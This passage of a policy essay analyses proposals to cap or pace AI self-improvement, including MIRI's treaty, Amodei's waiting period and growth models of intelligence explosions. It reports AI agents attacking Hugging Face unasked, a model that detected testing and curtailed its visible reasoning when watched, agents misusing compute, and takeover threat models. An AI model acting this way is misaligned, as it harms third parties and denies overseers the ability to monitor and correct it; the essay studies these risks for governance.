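But inference is easier than training to spread across hidden chips. Copies of a model can work together by exchanging short messages, so a project could divide them among dozens of small clusters with ordinary internet connections. The treaty treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal if the chips together exceeded the limit, but it would be hard to detect.

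*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that governance through training thresholds would stop working if developers came to rely on much more compute when they run models. But this shift would also make freely downloadable weights less important, presumably because fewer people could afford the chips to use them well. On that view, among old models, treaty inspectors should worry most about those running in large data centres.

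The agreement would already require an operator to switch off its chips if inspectors could not establish that the chips were free of prohibited activity. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a facility must be able to show that its chips are not performing prohibited research, as well as prohibited training. On a strict reading, a company that could not prove that its chatbots were not helping with AI research would have to shut them down, even though the agreement is supposed to preserve existing AI services.

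A less drastic solution would be to withdraw only the models that are best at AI research and screen the use of the others. That could work for models whose weights remain with their developers, but not for those whose weights are already public. The longer states wait, the better the public models will be at AI research. The case for the agreement is therefore strongest if no existing model is good enough at AI research to automate it. Whether that is still true is an empirical question, and lowering the FLOP threshold would not make existing models less capable.

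### What it would cost, and why not wait

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would go without the benefits of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They cannot say how much those benefits would have been worth. To reduce the loss, they would let people keep today's models and allow exemptions for systems such as medical technology and self-driving cars, some of which could exceed the training ceiling.

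They also call limits on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and expect their own to cover a somewhat broad range of AI research. The same training method can be used for a medical model or a general one, so officials would have to judge which kind of model the research was for. Some scientists would probably stop harmless research rather than risk breaking the rules.

Verification would bring foreign inspectors into private data centres and give officials access to code and training data, and secrets could leak. Verification might become less intrusive and leaks less likely as the technology improves. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could use and that operators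 could quickly fit to existing data centres. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into the chips is probably two to five years away, so they want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first.

Enforcement could be more dangerous than inspection. The treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, but as a last resort it authorises sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities, including those in countries that never signed. The team thinks deterrence requires a credible threat of force. The United States and China would review each use of force, but a false accusation could still start a conflict that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

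Governments could also misuse the central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. The team replies that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument works only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without the treaty. Someone who shares Narayanan's view that progress will be gradual and depend on people would think the treaty required a great deal of surveillance for little benefit.

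Scher and colleagues give several reasons for states to accept all this now rather than continue and pause later. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop a dangerous capability, so states that plan to stop just in time could stop too late. AI chips will spread, and governments may build secret facilities once they understand what is at stake. Once someone has trained a model that can automate AI research, a pause would also need the invasive controls on inference.

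The last reason is the most convincing because it holds whether automated research is one year away or ten, as long as states cannot tell which. Its strength depends on how harmful an overshoot would be. If automated research turned out to be slow and easy to supervise, states could let it begin and still have time to act, and a decades-long halt would have sacrificed a great deal for nothing.

Some people would go further and use automated researchers to solve alignment, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies became much more cautious, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to trust the systems' work, or find ways to get useful work from systems they didn't trust. An early cap is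 also a gamble, as MIRI admits of its own ceiling, but states can raise a cap that turns out to be too low.

### The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI. The draft has the same training limits and the same allowance of 16 H100s. According to a footnote, this allowance is twice what the book describes as clearly safe.

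This proposal differs from Scher and colleagues' mainly in who decides and how much research it restricts. An international agency would answer to a council of fifteen countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the council would decide most matters by majority vote. No single state could block a tighter limit, which would help if AI were advancing quickly. But the United States or China could also be outvoted on a matter of national security, and neither is likely to accept that. Approval of training runs would be more lenient, since a developer could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, whereas Scher and colleagues require written consent from both powers.

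The If Anyone Builds It draft restricts any improvement in methods that makes frontier AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into paradigms other than machine learning, whether or not they might lead to superintelligence. This broader ban would leave fewer loopholes for an AI looking for better methods, but it would stop more harmless science and give inspectors more research to check.

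The drafts also differ on how to begin. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path in which the United States and China first share information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. The If Anyone Builds It draft advises in a footnote against smaller first steps that let AI research continue, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. A staged approach is politically more realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument against pausing later, since companies could train an automated researcher before any binding limits were agreed.

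## The case for slowing the research loop itself

A process rule restricts how companies use AI to build more AI, however capable the systems are. Its supporters think the danger comes mainly from the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, so they want to slow that loop directly. They can write the rule without knowing how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, and it can leave AI free to do almost any other work. But they have to define AI research, and somebody has to monitor how companies use unreleased models.

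The best-known supporter is Amodei, who asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. On 30 November he followed this with an outline of a law.

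### Amodei's waiting period

The law would apply only to companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that these companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, not only when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.

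The part aimed at the research loop is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Amodei presents the wait as a way to draw a line across the broad spectrum of self-improvement. He puts jobs such as writing code to filter training data at the harmless end, in the passage that Häggström (2026) reproduces in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. At the other end is full RSI, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

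However, his limit covers all of a new model's work on its successor during the waiting period and none of it afterward. The model could not write even a routine data filter for its successor on day 10, but by day 91 the waiting period would no longer stop it from designing the entire successor with nobody watching. Amodei calls the measure a speed limit to prevent full RSI, but the wait alone would only space out the generations. Any requirement for people to stay involved after the wait would have to come from the other parts of the law.

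Anthropic has begun a much shorter trial. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one.

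Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That probably sets Anthropic back more than the 14 days do, because the whole training run has to wait.

### One model generation under the rule

Suppose a company finishes training a model, B, on 1 March, and B is much better at research than the company's previous model, A. Under a 90-day wait, the company can't use B to develop the next model, C, until 30 May. Meanwhile it can test B, use it for safety research and, if regulators agree, sell it. The company's staff can also keep designing C with A's help.

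Work on C therefore slows down but doesn't stop. Suppose C requires research that would take people twelve months without AI, and that A makes research twice as fast and B makes it three times as fast. If the company could use B from the start, it would finish in four months. Under the rule, it does half the work with A during the 90-day wait and the other half in two months with B, so the wait delays C by one month.

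If B made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay C by nearly two and a half months. The rule has the most effect when a new model is a large advance, which is also when people most need the time. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose a similar rule, since they would expect it to change little.

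A company could reduce the delay further by using the wait to train the next model, which takes months whoever designed the run. If the company had already designed C with A's help, it could train C while B was waiting and lose almost no time. The length of the wait is therefore an upper limit on the delay to each generation and a poor estimate of the actual delay.

The wait would also give testers a chance to examine B before it worked on C. If B were misaligned, it might sabotage the research or train C to share its own goals. If testers found the fault during the 90 days, the company could fix or withdraw B before then.

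That benefit depends on the quality of the tests as well as the number of days. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes outside tests of OpenAI's Astra model. Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and when the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another two months of similar tests might not have settled whether Astra was safe, and the result would have made no difference unless somebody had the power to act on it.

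### Why Amodei would not stop

The rest of the law could provide that power. Amodei would have an agency set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute but proposes no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's perplexity limits are one attempt to supply a measure.

Companies already use such thresholds in their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found them in every company policy it studied, for dangers including automated AI research. The main change under Amodei's law would be that an agency set the thresholds and could enforce them. But to block a training run in advance, the agency would have to predict what the model could do, and the difficulty of predicting this led MIRI to choose compute.

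Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

In his September essay, Amodei also argues that slowing down would be more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. He thought the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compares slowing down at that stage to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

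MIRI would stop before AI can automate research, partly because controls on inference become necessary after that point, whereas Amodei would keep working with models near it because they are the most informative to study. His approach is better if researchers can learn enough from each generation to make the next one safe, and if they can recognise when they have not.

Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the November essay for either belief. He would like Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The question separates reasons Amodei gives together. If Amodei answered yes, his real objection would be that rivals might not stop, and a verifiable treaty would remove it. If he answered no, he would have to defend his confidence that companies can build the technology safely, and he could no longer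 rely on the fear of authoritarian states.

### Earlier and stricter demands

Scientists proposed a limit on self-improvement well before Amodei did. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed on several "red lines". Under one of them, an AI system could make copies of itself or upgrade itself only if people expressly approved the step and helped to carry it out. This rule would prohibit full RSI, but a company could comply by having someone approve each step of a largely automated process.

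By 2026 the concern had spread to the companies' own staff. In July, employees of every American frontier company signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people signed. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support.

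Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, interpret the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address the risk. Someone who doubts the first claim can still sign, because the letter calls for the means to slow down but not for their use yet. Fist and Khan take a similar position and favour preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

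In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had worked out how to make it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). This goes further than Amodei's waiting period, after which work on the next model could resume. That period would end after 90 days unless an agency extended it, while Türk's limit would stay until the research was done.

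Later that month a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, credits them with recognising that companies cannot manage the risks alone, and says world leaders have called for an international governance institution. But he treats these as first steps, to which countries still need to add Türk's limit on self-improvement. A civil-society Statement on RSI from the same year asks for an independently verified threshold, which would take the decision about when to proceed away from the companies.

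Some American politicians want to go further. Representative Ro Khanna told Amodei that "we need to stop, ban self-improving AI", as quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He describes systems that improve themselves beyond human capability until people lose control. Banning those systems would not affect most of today's AI-assisted research, unlike a ban on all AI that helps to improve AI, which would also cover the data filters.

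### Longer delays

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* aims to delay superintelligence by about ten years. This year-by-year scenario is meant to show how the group's recommendations might work if governments followed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, says on a Lawfare podcast that companies in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030 at full speed, but build it in 2040 after a deal between the United States and China. The two countries make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels it has to race.

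Kokotajlo mainly advises against automating AI research and then letting the systems improve themselves as fast as they can. His first worry is loss of control, but he thinks the process would be dangerous even if the AI obeyed its makers perfectly. A company with many obedient superintelligences might be able to take over a government. Rival states would foresee this and might start a war to prevent it. Better alignment would not remove either danger, so a rule that let companies proceed once their models were well aligned would not satisfy him.

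In August 2026 the group suggested rules that the United States could adopt without waiting for China. One, which resembles Amodei's but lasts much longer, would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company produced a better model every three months, its researchers would always be using one about three generations old.

The nine-month rule would probably make companies release models to the public before using them in their own research. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because society would have time to respond to each new ability before it sped up the next round of research. Under Amodei's shorter wait, a company might keep a model private until the wait was over.

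Another of the group's options restricts computing power regardless of which model uses it. Companies might have to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Compute use would be easier to measure than AI research. But the group would rather have the extra time later, and concedes that fixed shares would provide most of it while AI was still relatively weak. The nine-month rule would allow faster progress than fixed shares would at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones.

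The group would prefer a limit on risk if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would end in catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. In the group's example, the limit is roughly a 1 per cent chance per month of AI permanently taking control from humanity, which the group calls enormously high. The group also admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could abuse such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A waiting period is cruder, but harder for companies to dispute.

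### What counts as AI research?

Under a waiting period, an inspector still has to decide which work must wait. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy nonprofit, asks where ordinary AI development ends and RSI begins, and which set-ups need stricter protection. Her focus on set-ups shifts attention from a model's abilities to how a company uses the model. The same model might complete lines of code for an engineer at one company, and at another choose experiments, run them and train the next model on the results.

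To tell those two arrangements apart, an inspector could check who decides what to try next, whether the system can start a training run without a person's approval, and whether anyone understands the changes before they go into the successor. These checks would separate the extremes well enough, but they would work less well for cases in between. For example, an engineer might approve hundreds of AI proposals a day without reading them and still be in charge on paper.

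Amodei's rule partly avoids this problem because no one has to identify the point where assistance becomes RSI. The rule covers any use of the new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, so it delays both the engineer's code completion and the automated laboratory. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some trial and error, to recognise AI research from a record of what a model did. Deciding whether a task is AI research seems easier than deciding how much human judgement went into it.

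But his rule also applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", another vague term, and a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Each monthly update might be too small to trigger the wait, even if a year of updates added up to a large improvement. An agency could prevent this by comparing each update with the best model that had already completed its wait. The AI Futures Project's rule needs no such comparison because it depends on when training finished. It would only have to restart the wait after any further training.

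Leaving these terms to be defined later would be risky. Four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, officials had yet to settle which incidents they must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Four years would be far too long to spend settling what counts as a significantly more capable model.

### Work that outsiders cannot see

Even a precise rule would be useless if nobody could check whether companies were following it. Outsiders can't distinguish a company's use of its own models from its other computing. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress notes that companies don't have to disclose most of the relevant information about how they develop AI, so they publish it in a limited way or not at all. According to Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which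 tests AI models for deception, wants governments to require reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated.

A company may not fully know what its own systems are doing, either. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers use tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. A waiting period would need the same protection. Even if the company forbade its staff to use the new model to develop its successor, an agent doing permitted work might pass some of the job to that model without telling anyone. The paper also recommends that developers quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research.

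Amodei's main answer is to put evaluators inside the companies, which he calls the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. According to Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026), such an evaluator would have a desk in the office, a badge, a company computer and permissions like those of the company's own risk teams. An evaluator with this access could read the logs of a new model's work during its first 90 days and ask the engineers about anything odd, which an inspector visiting for an afternoon could not do.

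Anthropic committed to this in September and has since started working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI made the same promise. Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment but says it has not fully held up in practice. The companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Those secrets include the training methods a new model would help improve. If evaluators can't see that work, they can't tell whether the company is keeping to the wait.

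The number of evaluators matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework built around compulsory testing by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore constrain developers only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. A waiting period that ended automatically would have a similar weakness, because an overworked agency would let it lapse before finishing its checks. A safer rule would extend the wait until the checks were done.

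### The exemption for safety work

Amodei has good reasons to exempt safety work. New models may be the best tools for finding faults in themselves and in the systems around them. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. A rule barring the strongest model from this work could leave a company easier to hack, and anyone who stole the model would ignore the waiting period.

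But safety research and capability research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into products that millions of people use. During the wait, a company with no intention of cheating could assign a new model to study how to make AI follow instructions more reliably, then use the results to build a better automated researcher.

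The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and doubts that a regulator could separate them when the company knows so much more about the work. It proposes requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from work done with compute they classify as being for safety research. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

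This is a clever idea because an auditor only has to check that the company published the work, not judge what it was for. But a company that feared leaks might keep its most advanced methods out of its safety research, which would then be less informative about the models that matter. The scheme also suits security work badly, since a company can't publish a weakness it hasn't yet fixed. And publication would spread any capability advance to everyone, including foreign rivals. The group would begin with only 5 per cent of compute and raise the share if the results seemed good.

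The simplest alternative is to exempt only testing of the model. The AI Futures Project would accept that if the other exceptions proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. An evaluator would then only have to confirm that nobody inside the company was using the new model except to test it, which is much easier than judging the purpose of thousands of tasks. A company could probably bear the loss for 14 days, but over nine months it would give up a great deal of useful safety work.

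### Rivals outside the rule

A company that waits alone lets its competitors catch up. Rodriguez points out that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, complains that Amodei will not adopt the 60 to 90 days at Anthropic without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay unconditionally.

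A law would solve this problem among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead. If each 90-day wait delayed a generation of models by its full length, three waits would set American companies back nine months. The loss would be smaller if American researchers kept working with older models, but a government worried about China would want to know how much smaller before it agreed.

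The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones by leaving them less to copy. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American systems and could steal American methods. This argument would weaken as Chinese companies caught up, because they would gain less from copying.

Amodei would protect the lead by tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, while seeking an agreement with China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The two countries agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a shared limit on research.

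Kokotajlo now regrets that little of importance happens in *Plan A* until the United States and China make their deal. He thinks domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely, since America would be asking China to accept rules America had already tried. A waiting period suits that approach because the parties could start with a few weeks and extend it together.

They would also have to verify each other's compliance. Evaluators working inside laboratories might be enough within the United States, but each government would be reluctant to let the other's officials read its best laboratories' research logs. Brakel wants countries to invest in verification built into hardware, to make a future deal with China possible. But chips running AI research look much like chips running anything else, as the MIRI agreement showed in the case of inference. Hardware checks could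 more easily measure how much computing a laboratory did than determine what it was for. An international process rule might therefore have to limit the compute available for research, as the AI Futures Project's shares do, even if a domestic rule relied on evaluators.

### Slower progress towards the same place

Even if lawmakers solved all of these problems and every company observed the wait honestly, Häggström's objection would remain. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day trial, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

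He supports this with a short calculation. He assumes that AI needs six more generations to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that no progress happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic. The true delay would be shorter because people and older models would keep working during the waits.

With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives between 12 and 18 months. That is within the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk, but it assumes that all other progress stops. By Amodei's standard, the legal minimum would barely be enough, and the agency would probably have to use its power to extend the wait. The trial is far too short to achieve his aim, and it would mainly show whether a company can follow such a rule.

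Other critics also think he would allow too much. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". This is true of the waiting period if each new model is enough of an improvement. A company could wait two months between generations and still progress faster every year, because the research after each wait would take less and less time. Eventually the waits would take up most of the time between models. A fixed wait would then limit how often a company could use a new model in its research, but not how much more capable each one was.

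Amodei could reply that his law does more than impose a waiting period. Regulators could also block a dangerous training run, and the thresholds would hold back a model whose safety had not kept up. These powers could halt development for years if necessary. Whether they would do so depends on where an agency sets the thresholds, which Amodei leaves it to decide, and on how well it can judge safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous development with official permission.

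Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether AI capability should have a permanent limit. Amodei thinks AI can be built safely and that the situation requires a rule without such a limit. His thresholds would let companies continue whenever safety had improved enough. Mowshowitz doubts that people could keep control of superintelligent AI, and says that not building it is the only plan he knows that is neither unstable nor something worse. He thinks a waiting period could be useful on the way to a ban but could not replace one.

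A process rule, such as a waiting period, could still support an endpoint cap by giving governments time to see the limit approaching. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes connecting the two by setting the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted systems would need at least a chosen length of time to reach gravely dangerous ones. If better models or methods shortened this breakout time, regulators would lower the limit. A waiting period could lengthen the breakout time for companies that obeyed it, but regulators would still have to set the limit for a team that did not.

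## Whether automated research can outrun a fixed amount of compute

How long a team would need to get from permitted AI to superintelligence depends partly on how much it could improve its AI through better methods, without more computing power. Premise 2 of the objection is that automated research can raise capability without breaking the cap, and premise 3 is that it can raise capability enough to cross the line. Economists have studied a closely related question: could AI that did all AI research make progress keep accelerating on the chips companies already had? They call this a software intelligence explosion. A cap could fail without one if permitted AI were already close to superintelligence, and an explosion could end before reaching superintelligence. But the economists' models show what the two premises depend on.

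### The standard growth model

The model tracks software efficiency, S, which is the amount of useful AI work that developers get from a given amount of compute. It improves as follows:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is 0.5, a company that quadruples its researchers only doubles its rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

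While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises with S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so each improvement takes less time than the last if λ/β is above 1 and more time if it is below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for a ratio of 1.2, and the first doubling of S takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take seven and a half months. If λ is 0.4 instead, the ratio is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take fourteen months.

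Economists care whether the ratio is above or below 1 because that decides whether growth explodes or fades. In this example, a treaty with a thousandfold margin would fail in under eight months if the ratio were above 1 and in just over a year if it were below. The ratio matters more when the margin is larger. A millionfold gain would take eleven months at a ratio of 1.2 and three and a half years at 0.8.

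### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from historical data. If efficiency has improved at a steady rate while research input grew, the extra input must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

Eth and Davidson (2025) used this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's later Forethought model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also allows for diminishing returns to parallel work and an upper limit on software efficiency. Other estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion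 debate needs experiments*, and from a study of computer chess by Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli presents these estimates alongside his own.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Progress in several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
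| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which favours the objection, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The data are also too weak to support such precise figures. Tadepalli gets 1.07 because he estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Combining his figure for staff with Epoch AI's range for efficiency, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, gives a ratio that could be anything from 0.8 to 4.5.

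The growth in research input is uncertain too. Companies publish few figures on how many of their employees do research. They have also bought far more chips for those employees, which a count of staff leaves out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, average the growth of the inputs, weighting each by how much companies spend on it. They cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If staff and chips had equal weight, Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

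Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since the inputs come from noisy historical data. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five of his other inputs would remove only 24%. Companies could therefore remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how much compute their recent models needed.

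### Doing more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, if they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do, from the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

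An intelligence explosion needs fast progress both in reducing the compute AI uses and in expanding the range of research tasks it can do. If AI needed less compute but still couldn't do some essential tasks, the people doing those tasks would limit the pace of research. If AI could do more tasks but needed as much compute as before, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work and would gain no extra researchers.

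Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is rising from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which a cap would freeze. Even with only the software share, his central estimate is that capability improves more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. The range is wide and includes rates too slow for an explosion, but efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of his simulations.

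If Tadepalli is right, a cap on training compute would roughly halve the growth in time horizons, and AI would still learn new research tasks quickly. But he models research as if it needed only thinking, and leaves out the compute that researchers use to test their ideas.

### When experiments hold research back

AI researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. A company that added a million artificial researchers but no chips might have more good ideas than it could test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this bottleneck one of the strongest objections to such an explosion.

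Economists express the idea by splitting research input into labour, L, and compute for experiments, K:

R = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Enough clever planning can make up for a shortage of experiments if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

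Suppose L and K both start at 1, α is 0.5, and K stays fixed while AI supplies more labour. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1/L + 1/K). As L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero and R approaches 2. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and R approaches 0.5^(−4), which is 16.

| Elasticity σ | R with 10× labour | R with 100× | R with 1,000× | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
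| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no limit |

If R has a limit, automation causes a burst of progress that fades, because research input stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. The growth rate of S falls back to its starting value once S has risen by a factor of R's limit raised to the power λ/β. If λ/β is 1, that happens after a 2-fold gain when σ is 0.5 and a 16-fold gain when σ is 0.8. After that, research would go more slowly than before automation, even with unlimited AI labour.

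This counts against premise 3. Suppose σ is 0.8, λ and β are both 0.5, and efficiency was improving tenfold a year when automation began. Even with unlimited labour, improving efficiency a thousandfold would take more than six years. Today's pace would achieve that in three, but only if companies kept adding people and chips every year, as they do now.

The limits of 2 and 16 come from the assumption that labour and compute count equally at the start, which nobody has established. For a company with thousands of chips and one slow engineer, the same α and a σ of 0.5 would imply that adding any number of brilliant colleagues could at most double its research, which is absurd. Labour would be so scarce there that it should have a far larger weight. If α is 0.9, the limits become 10 and 10,000. How much automation can increase research therefore depends on both σ and whether companies are now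 shorter of good researchers or of chips.

### What the companies' spending shows

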